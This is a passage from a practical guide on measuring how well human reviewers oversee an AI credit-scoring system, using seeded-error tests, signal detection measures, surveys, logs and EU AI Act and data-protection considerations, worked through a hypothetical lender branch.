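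The test must not affect real people. Evans and colleagues prevented the planted cases from being officially interpreted. They told a radiologist that a case was planted only if she tried to enter a final abnormal report. At branch A, each planted file should have an invented applicant, and the software must not send a letter, contact a credit bureau or count the file in the daily ranking of reviewers. The assessor should check these safeguards with one file before planting 20. AESIA, the Spanish agency, would allow forced errors only in a test environment. That is safer, but reviewers would know that no applicant was waiting for an answer and might work differently.

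Afterwards, the assessor goes through the missed errors with each reviewer in private and asks whether she noticed anything odd at the time. One reviewer may have noticed nothing, while another may have seen the payslip but been afraid to contradict the system. Both confirmed the decline, so the assessor cannot tell from their decisions alone whether the problem is critical engagement or psychological safety. The conversation can also expose faults in the test. If the screen never gave access to the payslip, the reviewer could not have caught the error, and the result shows a problem with the screen.

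### Ability to spot errors and readiness to override

Suppose branch A and another branch, B, each review 200 cases, including 20 seeded errors. Branch A's reviewers catch 12 of the errors and wrongly override 9 of the 180 sound outputs. Branch B's reviewers catch 16 errors but wrongly override 54 sound outputs.

Branch B caught more errors, but it also overrode far more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, called d′ ("d-prime"), from the readiness to override, called c (the "criterion"). Both use two proportions. H is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and F is the share of sound outputs that they override. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

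d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.50) is 0, and Z(0.84) is about 1. Any spreadsheet can calculate it.

For branch A, H is 12/20 = 0.60 and F is 9/180 = 0.05. Z(0.60) is 0.253 and Z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ = 0.253 + 1.645 = 1.90 and c = −0.5 × (0.253 − 1.645) = 0.70.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
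|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Sound outputs wrongly overridden | 9 of 180 (5%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 35% |
| Correct decisions | 91.5% | 71% |
| d′ | 1.90 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.70 | −0.16 |

A d′ of 0 means that reviewers override wrong and sound outputs equally often, and higher values are better. A positive c means that reviewers are reluctant to override, and a negative c means that they override readily. The best value of c depends on how rare wrong outputs are and how much harm each kind of reviewer mistake does.

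Branch B's reviewers were worse than branch A's at telling wrong outputs from sound ones, though a manager who saw only the override rates might think they were more independent. They caught four more errors than branch A's reviewers but wrongly overrode 45 more sound outputs. If they were as reluctant to override as branch A's reviewers, with a c of 0.70 and their own d′ of 1.37, they would catch about half of the errors and wrongly override about 8% of the sound outputs, which is worse than branch A on both measures.

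The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for these measures. Someone who confirmed all 200 recommendations without reading them would be right 90% of the time, almost as often as branch A.

The lender should not yet conclude that branch A's reviewers are better judges. With only 20 errors, catching 12 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, and catching 16 gives about 58% to 92%. The difference in d′ is 0.53, but its interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4, so the two branches could be equally good at telling wrong outputs from sound ones. The difference in c is much clearer because it is estimated partly from 360 sound outputs. The lender can therefore conclude that branch B overrides more readily, but the test only suggests that it discriminates less well. Seeding 80 errors would narrow the interval for a 60% catch rate to about 49% to 70%.

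Results for individuals are much weaker. Each of branch A's four reviewers would see about five of the 20 errors, and if one caught three of them, the interval would be roughly 23% to 88%. If she caught all five, H would be 1 and Z(H) would be infinite. A common fix, also used in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), replaces 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of errors she saw. That gives 0.90 here, but much of her d′ would then come from this rule rather than her work.

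The design of the screen can also change c. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some could explore the evidence without a recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence than the control group to decide that a theme was present, while those who explored the evidence did not differ significantly from the control group. If branch A redesigns its screen and accuracy stays the same, the assessor should still check whether reviewers now make different kinds of mistakes.

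### Why reviewers miss rare errors

One file in ten was wrong in branch A's test, but perhaps only 1% or 2% are wrong in its ordinary work. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for road hazards and skin lesions.

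Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers during normal screening, when about 1% of cases showed cancer. Six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in screening. The setting also differed, but the radiologists presumably tried at least as hard during screening, when they thought the patients were real.

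Signal detection theory helps explain these misses. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (c rose), but their ability to tell targets from other things (d′) did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies reported larger shifts, so the published figures may exaggerate the size of the shift.

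A similar shift at branch A would make the test overstate how many wrong outputs the reviewers catch in daily work. If their d′ stayed at 1.90 but c rose from 0.70 to 1.10 because errors are rarer there, they would catch 44% of wrong outputs instead of 60%, even though they were no worse at judging files. They would also wrongly override only 2% of sound outputs instead of 5%, so the lender might think that their work had improved.

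It is unclear how much a test with 10% errors overstates a team's performance. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed compared detection when targets appeared in about half of the images with detection when they appeared in 2% to 5%. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) treated 10% as rare, so a test at that level may already produce part of the drop in detection. But detection can keep falling as targets become rarer still. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from an airport-scanner game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So the rarity of each kind of error may matter as well as the overall error rate.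 For example, Branch A's system might be wrong in 2% of files but mishandle missing bank statements in only one file in a thousand.

Some researchers have found no such effect, or have found a way to avoid it. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports a task in which even novices did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses are hasty responses, which people correct if they have the chance. Letting people correct their responses did not remove the effect in later experiments with realistic images of luggage. All of these experiments involved searching images, whereas credit reviewers compare documents with a recommendation. It is reasonable to expect branch A's reviewers to miss more errors in daily work than in the test, but this research is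 not enough to calculate how many more.

### Lessons from airport screening

Airport screeners almost never see a real weapon. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. The software reveals the test when the screener reports the weapon, and alerts her if she misses it. This lets the airport test and train screeners during normal work without bringing a weapon to the checkpoint.

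Planting targets measures people's performance, but it is less clear that it improves their performance. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways a team led by Wolfe tried to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only adding short bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. In branch A, this would be similar to making the reviewers behave more like branch B's. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A lender that wants to catch more errors might therefore do better to pay for a second reviewer than for a permanent programme of planted errors.

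Feedback can even make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in c when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, which may teach people to expect nothing. Branch A's reviewers could likewise become more reluctant to override if the software showed them after every file that they had been right to confirm. Threat image projection avoids much of this because the feedback concerns only the planted weapons. Branch A could do the same by giving feedback only on the seeded errors, in the debrief.

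The assessor could also plant errors more slowly. If four reviewers each handle 200 files a week, they get through 2,000 files in two and a half weeks. Planting 20 errors among those files would raise the error rate only from about 2% to 3%, and planting 80 at the same pace would take ten weeks. Evans and colleagues similarly kept the rate of cancer in the radiologists' work at about 1%, and suggested that hospitals could turn the method into a routine audit. Checking every recommendation in 2,000 files would take a lot of work, so the assessor could estimate wrong overrides from a random sample.

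### What logs can and cannot show

Logs cost much less than a seeded-error test, and the lender has to keep them anyway. An assessor can use them to decide where to look more closely, but review times, override rates and appeals can all be misleading.

Short review times can show that a reviewer did not check a file properly. If nobody can open and read a payslip in less than 40 seconds, then a reviewer who confirmed a decline after 15 seconds did not read it. Long times are much weaker evidence of a proper check, because the reviewer may have answered the phone with the file open. Averages also hide a common pattern in which a reviewer skims most files in seconds and spends several minutes on a few. More time does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In the experiment by Benk and Miller, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, against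 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation, but were not significantly more accurate.

A fall in review time over several months is worth investigating. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. But branch A's reviewers may also have become faster because they know the screen better or the lender fixed a slow connection.

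No single range of override rates is healthy for every system. If the lender set an alarm for any rate below 5%, perfect reviewers would trigger it, because they would override only the 2% of recommendations that were wrong. Breaking the rate down by the AI's stated confidence helps, because reviewers should normally override more often when the system is unsure. If they override 3% of recommendations at every confidence level, they may be ignoring the stated confidence.

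The opposite pattern can be misleading too. Suppose branch A's reviewers override 15% of low-confidence recommendations and almost none of the high-confidence ones. After the faulty update, the system might give high confidence scores to recommendations that wrongly treat applicants without bank statements as having no income. Reviewers who relied on the scores would miss those errors. The assessor should therefore give some of the seeded errors high confidence scores.

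Reversals on appeal are closer to real outcomes, because someone has looked at the case again. But they depend on who appeals. Suppose two branches each wrongly decline 100 applicants. At one, five appeal and four succeed. The other explains appeals clearly in its letters, so 30 appeal and 24 succeed. The second branch has six times as many reversals, although both made the same number of mistakes and 80% of appeals succeeded at each. Customers who were wrongly approved have no reason to appeal, so those errors appear only if the customers later fail to repay. An appeal officer who sees the original recommendation may also defer to it, as the first reviewer did, and leave the wrong decision in place.

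Most logs also leave out the circumstances of a decision. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Futurium platform, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a clinician saw when she overrode an AI, the confidence score, the model version and whether she could still intervene. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts are lost unless the system records them at the time. This is practitioners' opinion, but the point is sound. At branch A, the log should record at least the screen the reviewer saw, the documents available to her, those she opened, the model version, and whether an override would still have reached the applicant's letter. Otherwise, an assessor might blame a reviewer for ignoring a payslip that arrived the day after her decision.

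### Testing skill without the AI

If a reviewer confirms a wrong recommendation, she may lack the skill to judge the file, or may have the skill but defer to the system. To find out which, the assessor can give her some files with the recommendation hidden and others of similar difficulty with a wrong recommendation showing. The assessor should assign files to the two conditions at random to reduce the chance that one set is harder.

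Suppose branch A's reviewers judge 90% of the files correctly without a recommendation but only 60% when they see a wrong one. They know how to assess an application, so the lender should examine whether the screen design, time pressure or fear of contradicting the system is causing the extra errors. If they get 60% right in both conditions, the wrong recommendation is probably not the main problem, and they may need training or better documents.

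Unaided skill may also decline once people rely on AI. As evidence, Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared colonoscopies done without AI at several medical centres before and after doctors there began using it routinely. The doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes, such as different patients or heavier workloads, could explain some of the decline. It also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught an AI system's mistakes. Still, a reviewer who can no longer assess an application herself has little to compare the AI's recommendation with.

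The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, argues that organisations should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system and to practise regularly without it, as pilots do by flying without the autopilot. The article gives no data showing that such practice preserves oversight skills, but the proposal would be easy to try. If each reviewer at branch A decided five files a week before seeing the recommendation, the lender would have 100 unaided decisions from each of them after 20 weeks. It could compare a sample of these with an experienced lender's judgement to see whether each reviewer's skill was changing.

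The lender needs a baseline for this comparison, so it should test new reviewers before they start using the system. Some of branch A's junior reviewers may have joined after the credit system arrived and never learned to decide applications without it. Their scores would have been low from the start, so the comparison would show no decline.

### Linking survey scores to test results

Once the lender has both survey scores and test results, it can check whether they are related. The assessor should write down the expected relationships before looking at the data:

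- Critical engagement should go with a higher d′, because people who examine the evidence should be better at telling wrong outputs from sound ones.
- Psychological safety should go with a lower c, because people who are less afraid should act on weaker doubts. According to the debriefs, they should also override more of the errors they noticed.
- Ownership should go with opening more documents before confirming, if people who regard a decision as theirs take more trouble over it.

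Using d′ and c separately is better than using a single measure of accuracy. In Benk and Miller's study, people with more knowledge of the task had a higher d′, but knowledge had no effect on c. If safety were found to be related to c but not to d′ in branch A, reviewers who felt safer would be more ready to override the AI without being better judges. The lender would then have a reason to improve reviewers' skills as well as their confidence.

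The lender would have to pool reviewers from many branches, as it would to validate reworded survey items. With only four people, a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, would appear about three times in ten even if survey scores and test results were unrelated.

Unreliable measures also make a real relationship look weaker. An assessor can expect to see roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation between critical engagement and d′ is 0.50, the survey's reliability is 0.8, and the test's is 0.4 because it has only a few seeded errors per person, she can expect to see a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.28. She would need about 100 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Seeding more errors per person would make the test more reliable and reduce the number of reviewers she needs.

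Psychological safety is a property of a team, so the assessor should compare each branch's average score with that branch's test results. The average is meaningful only if the branch's members give similar enough answers. Forty branches with four reviewers each would supply 40 data points, not 160. Branches may differ in their customers and workloads, so each should receive seeded files of the same difficulty.

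Reviewers should answer the survey before they learn their test results, since someone who has just heard that she missed eight errors may rate herself differently. To match survey answers to test results, the assessor needs a code for each person. This raises data protection questions that the lender has to settle before it collects any data.

None of the seven oversight instruments compared earlier has a published correlation between its scores and the errors its respondents catch. The closest evidence comes from Lau and colleagues, who found a weak link between scores on their scale and accuracy in judging a chatbot's statements. Kioskli and colleagues plan to use incident logs for trustSense, but these will leave out any error that nobody noticed.

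## Combining the results and reporting them

After the survey and the tests, the lender's managers will probably ask the assessor for one number. On a five-point scale, branch A's four reviewers average 2.6 for psychological safety, 4.4 for critical engagement and 4.1 for ownership. The mean of these scores is 3.7 and the minimum is 2.6. Managers who saw only the mean would probably leave the branch alone, and if they saw only the minimum, they would know there was a problem but not which of the three areas it was in.

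### Averages and minimum rules

Averaging is defensible when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. It also works for the seven items of the safety scale, which are overlapping signs of a single quality. A minimum rule is defensible when every part is necessary. For example, a reviewer who never opens a document won't find the bank-statement error, however courageous she is.

The choice between them therefore implies a claim about how oversight works. A lender that uses the mean assumes that an extra point of critical engagement fully makes up for a missing point of safety. Branch A would get the same 3.7 if it scored 3.7 on all three dimensions. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), who study how to combine indicators, call this property compensability and count it as a drawback of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean, a common compromise, gives branch A 3.6, so it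 barely reflects the weakness either.

A lender that uses the minimum, as Noureddine's framework does, assumes that only the weakest part matters. That assumption is also too strong for branch A. A frightened reviewer is less likely to override a recommendation, but she may still do it if she feels strongly that the decision is hers. However, she cannot knowingly correct an error she has not noticed, so critical engagement is closer to being necessary than psychological safety is.

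When one step depends on another, even the minimum can be too high an estimate. If reviewers notice 80% of wrong outputs and act on half of those, they correct 40%, which is lower than either figure. This calculation works with rates from a test but not with survey scores, because a score such as 2.6 out of 5 is not a probability.

Using the minimum also assumes that the scales are comparable. People may find it easier to agree that they check carefully than that their managers forgive mistakes, so the lowest score may come from the scale whose statements are hardest to agree with. Random error also lowers the minimum. If a team's true score were 4.0 on all three dimensions, with a typical error of 0.3, the lowest of its three measured scores would average about 3.75.

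Ivey's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic*, a Canadian business school's form for scoring AI projects, combines a total score with a rule that can override it. The form scores reversibility, stewardship and criticality (how high the stakes are) from 0 to 1, then adds the first two scores to 1 minus the criticality score. Totals below 1.0 are red, and totals of 2.0 or more can be green. A project with 0.4 for reversibility, 0.4 for stewardship and 0 for criticality totals 1.8, which would be yellow, but the separate rule turns it red because reversibility and stewardship are both weak. If its stewardship score rose to 0.5, it would be yellow.

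With enough branches, the lender could test which rule fits by comparing branches that score low on safety and high on engagement with branches that score in the middle on both. The mean is a fair summary if the two groups catch similar shares of planted errors, but not if the low-safety branches do much worse. Until the lender has that evidence, it should report the three scores separately.

### Weights, cut-offs and small teams

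Weights raise the same problem. trustSense weights its dimensions equally, but Kioskli and colleagues suggest that organisations could set their own weights with formal methods such as the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria two at a time. These methods can make people's judgements more consistent, but they cannot show that the judgements are right. With a pass mark of 3.5, branch A would fail with a total of 3.4 if safety counted for half of its score and the other dimensions for a quarter each, but it would pass with 3.9 if critical engagement counted for half instead.

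Even with equal weights, dimensions whose scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. If every branch scores between 4.0 and 4.3 for ownership but between 2.0 and 4.5 for safety, safety will largely determine how the branches rank.

A cut-off needs evidence that scores on either side of it mean different things. Ivey gives no basis for its zone boundaries. To defend a pass mark of 3.5, the lender would have to show that branches above it catch clearly more errors than branches below it. If the catch rate rises steadily with the score, any pass mark is a policy decision, and the lender should describe it as one.

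In a team of four, measurement error also limits what a score can show. All four reviewers answered the survey, but each might answer differently next week. The usual estimate of this error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − reliability). Suppose that scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.6 and that reliability is 0.65, the two-week figure Lau and colleagues found for their scale. One person's typical error is then 0.6 × √0.35 ≈ 0.35. The typical error for an average of four people is half that, about 0.18, which gives a 95% range of about ±0.35. Two such averages have to differ by about 0.5 before measurement error alone is an unlikely explanation.

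If all three scales are about this stable, branch A's safety score really is lower than the other two, but the assessor can't tell whether critical engagement is higher than ownership. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If a manager criticised an override in front of everyone the day before the survey, all four reviewers' safety scores might fall, and averaging them would not remove the effect.

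### Comparing the survey with the test

Branch A's reviewers caught only 12 of the 20 seeded errors, fewer than the lender might have expected from a critical engagement score of 4.4. Suppose the reviewers said in the private debriefs that they had doubted five of the eight wrong outputs they confirmed. People sometimes remember doubts they never had, but the logs show that the reviewers opened the payslips in those five files and not in the other three.

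The survey score therefore had some basis. The reviewers do examine most files, but they do not always act on what they find, which is consistent with their low safety score. If they had overridden all five outputs they doubted, they would have caught 17 of the 20 errors.

The ownership score of 4.1 needs a similar check. It is the average of the reviewers' scores for feeling responsible (4.4) and for regarding the decisions as their own (3.8). But they could have changed the outcome in only 14 of the 40 files the assessor checked, so the high score is partly a cause for concern, because reviewers may feel responsible for decisions they could not change.

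### A one-page finding for branch A

An honest assessor might write the following.

Branch A's reviewers did not meet the lender's standard for catching wrong recommendations. They examine most files but sometimes confirm recommendations they doubt. Fear of senior colleagues' reactions is the most likely reason, although lack of time may also contribute.

This finding covers the branch's four junior reviewers, all of whom took part. It applies to version 4.2 of the credit-scoring system and to personal loans. It does not cover the six senior staff, business loans or other branches.

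| Measure | Result | Lender's standard | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 5) | 2.6 | None | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| Critical engagement, self-reported (1 to 5) | 4.4 | None | 4.0 to 4.8 |
| Ownership (1 to 5) | 4.1 | None | 3.7 to 4.5 |
| Seeded errors caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | At least 80% | 39% to 78% |
| Sound outputs wrongly overridden | 9 of 180 (5%) | At most 5% | 3% to 9% |
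| Files where reviewers could have changed the outcome | 14 of 40 (35%) | None | 22% to 50% |

The assessment did not test what happens when the system fails, whether anyone can stop it, whether anyone would notice a pattern across many files, or how well reviewers decide without a recommendation. One test file in ten contained an error, far more than usual, so reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors in daily work. The results do not measure any individual's performance or show whether the lender complies with the AI Act.

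| Weakness | Remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers fear the reaction to an override | Stop making them defend overrides in front of all six senior staff; let them report problems to someone outside the branch | Senior staff and head office |
| Reviewers had too little time on 18 of 40 files | Give each reviewer fewer files; stop ranking reviewers by files closed | Senior staff |
| Reviewers could not open the documents they needed on 10 of 40 files | Give them access from the review screen | The lender's IT department and the provider |
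| An override would have come too late on 4 of 40 files | Hold each letter until the system has processed any override | The lender's IT department |
| Reviewers missed three seeded errors without opening the payslips | Practise on files with missing documents; open the payslips before confirming a decline | Reviewers, in working time that the branch provides |

Only the last remedy is mainly the responsibility of individual reviewers. A reviewer can practise, ask for a second opinion and report an override that did not work, but she cannot reduce her own caseload or change how senior staff treat her colleagues. The organisation should also make its own changes first. If the lender started with training, reviewers might notice more errors and still be unable to correct them.

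### How people misuse the scores

If branch A's manager has a target of 3.5 for psychological safety, the easiest way to reach it is to tell four people how to answer. He could do this without threatening anyone, by reminding them before the survey that low scores will bring more visits from head office. The assessor can make such coaching less useful by asking about specific events and comparing the answers with the debriefs, but it would be better if no manager's bonus depended on the survey.

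Managers can game the seeded-error test as well. If only the catch rate counts, a manager can tell reviewers to override whenever they have the slightest doubt. The branch might then resemble branch B, which caught more errors but also overrode far more outputs that were sound. A target for either the catch rate or the rate of wrongful overrides therefore needs a limit on the other.

The results are too noisy to rank or discipline individual reviewers, though some managers will want to use them that way. Each reviewer saw only about five seeded errors. Even if all four reviewers were equally good and caught 60% of errors in the long run, the highest scorer would catch at least two more than the lowest about three times in four. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would usually be punishing bad luck. This would also confirm what the frightened reviewers already suspected, and reviewers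 would answer the next survey less honestly.

A lender's good survey scores do not prove compliance with Article 14, which is about how the provider designs the system. The reviewers' confidence is also weak evidence that the stop procedure works. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, so no survey can. By then the standards bodies had published just one such standard for AI systems, on providers' quality management.

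A lender may also claim improvement because scores rose after a training course. Suppose it trains the branch with the lowest safety score, 2.6, against a branch average of 3.6. If branch scores have a reliability of 0.65, the expected second score is 3.6 − 0.65 × 1.0 = 2.95, even if the course does nothing. This rise of 0.35 is about as large as the rise in trustSense's pilot, which had no comparison group.

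For future pilots, Kioskli and colleagues suggest a stepped-wedge design, in which every site gets the training but at different times. The lender could put eight branches in random order, train two each quarter, and use the branches still waiting as the comparison. If scores rose by 0.5 in trained branches and by 0.3 in waiting ones, the course would account for about 0.2. That estimate would be rough with so few branches, but more convincing if the trained branches also caught more seeded errors.

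### Anonymity in a team of four

The lender needs detailed results to fix a problem, but in a small team these can reveal individuals' scores. If three of the four reviewers tell their manager that they each scored 4.0, and the published average for reviewers is 3.4, he can work out that the fourth scored 1.6. Leaving out the reviewers' average may not hide it. If the report gives an average of 3.8 for all ten staff and 4.6 for the six senior people, anyone can calculate that the four reviewers averaged 2.6. Comparing a later report with an earlier one can also reveal a newcomer's score if her colleagues' scores have stayed the same.

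Organisations often withhold results for very small groups. A minimum group size of five would protect branch A's reviewers completely, but the lender would learn nothing about them. The lender could pool their results with those of reviewers at other branches, though that would hide a problem that exists only at branch A.

A better compromise is for an outside assessor to keep the individual answers and give managers only the average and the causes that more than one reviewer mentioned. The reviewers could read the draft before managers do and ask the assessor to remove anything that identifies them. The assessor can give each reviewer feedback in private. Managers will not know who needs help, but they can still fix the workload, the overrides and the reporting channel. If a reviewer is still too easy to identify, the assessor should leave out the detail and report that the team was too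 small to publish it.

### Data protection and the works council

Logs of which documents a reviewer opened, and for how long, are her personal data. Under the GDPR, the lender must decide why it is collecting them before it starts, and it may collect only what that purpose requires. If the purpose is to assess oversight, the lender will find it hard to justify using the same logs in her performance appraisal a year later. The seeded-error test needs similar limits because it records each reviewer's mistakes.

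National law determines whether the lender must inform the works council, consult it or obtain its agreement. The AI Act does not replace those rules. *Recital 92*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that existing duties to inform and consult workers still apply. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better.

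A works council will probably want to know what the software records, who can see a named person's results, when the lender deletes them, and whether anyone can use them in a disciplinary case. It may also ask who would have to approve a new use. The lender should settle these points in writing before it plants the first error. Staff would also be more likely to answer honestly if the agreement ruled out using their results for discipline.

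### When a tool for assessing reviewers is itself high-risk

A spreadsheet that averages survey answers is unlikely to count as an AI system. But a lender might buy an AI tool that analyses how reviewers work, and Annex III of the Act lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly. Under them, either monitoring or evaluation is enough, even if it doesn't affect anyone's pay or hours, and performance includes both speed and quality of work.

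The draft's examples do not include credit reviewers, but they suggest how it would treat some tools at branch A:

| AI tool | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Scores each reviewer's care from her clicks and sends managers a ranking | High-risk |
| Keeps records only because the law requires them | Outside the category, unless the lender also uses them to evaluate reviewers |
| Warns a reviewer that she has not opened a payslip | Outside, if only she sees the warning and the tool does not push her to work faster |
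| Marks quizzes in a voluntary course and gives only the reviewer feedback | Outside; inside if the results feed into appraisals |
| Compiles existing attendance records for managers without scoring or flagging anyone | Inside, but probably exempt as a preparatory task |

Having a manager approve each ranking would not be enough to avoid the high-risk rules, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The exemptions for minor tasks do not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that tracks each reviewer's habits may well do that. The draft does exempt a tool that looks for bias in completed hiring decisions using anonymised data. A similar tool could look for patterns in past overrides, but branch A would struggle to anonymise the decisions of four people. The lender should check the final guidelines before relying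 on any of these distinctions.

If the tool is high-risk, the lender becomes the deployer of a second high-risk system. Under Article 26, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the tool. The law firm Freshfields also lists a duty to assign suitable overseers, so the lender would need someone to oversee the tool that evaluates its overseers. These duties start on 2 December 2027, like those for the credit system.

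The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the practices banned since February 2025. With narrow exceptions, the lender may not use AI to judge from a reviewer's face or voice whether she is bored or afraid.

### When to repeat the assessment

The finding should name the events that would make it out of date, and what the assessor would repeat after each.

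A new model version may make different mistakes, so the assessor should find out what the provider changed and repeat the test with planted errors of the kind the new version is likely to make. The assessor has less reason to repeat the safety survey, unless the update also changed how people work together.

When one of four reviewers leaves, a quarter of the survey evidence comes from someone no longer on the team. If she scored 2.6 for psychological safety and her replacement scored 4.6, the average would rise by half a point even though nobody had changed their mind. A new branch manager may matter even more, because reviewers' fear depends largely on how senior people react. The assessor should repeat the survey a few months after the manager arrives, once reviewers have seen how he responds to an override.

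If the number of files per reviewer goes up, the assessor should check again how often reviewers have enough time to change an outcome, and plant some errors on the busiest days. The lender should decide in advance how large an increase requires a new check. Otherwise it can dismiss each rise as too small to matter, until reviewers have half the time they had when the assessor last tested them.

After an incident, such as a batch of wrong declines, the lender should first preserve the logs, which it might otherwise delete after six months. The assessor can then plant the same kind of error among new files to see whether reviewers now catch it. She should also plant other kinds, because reviewers may be watching so closely for that error that they miss others.
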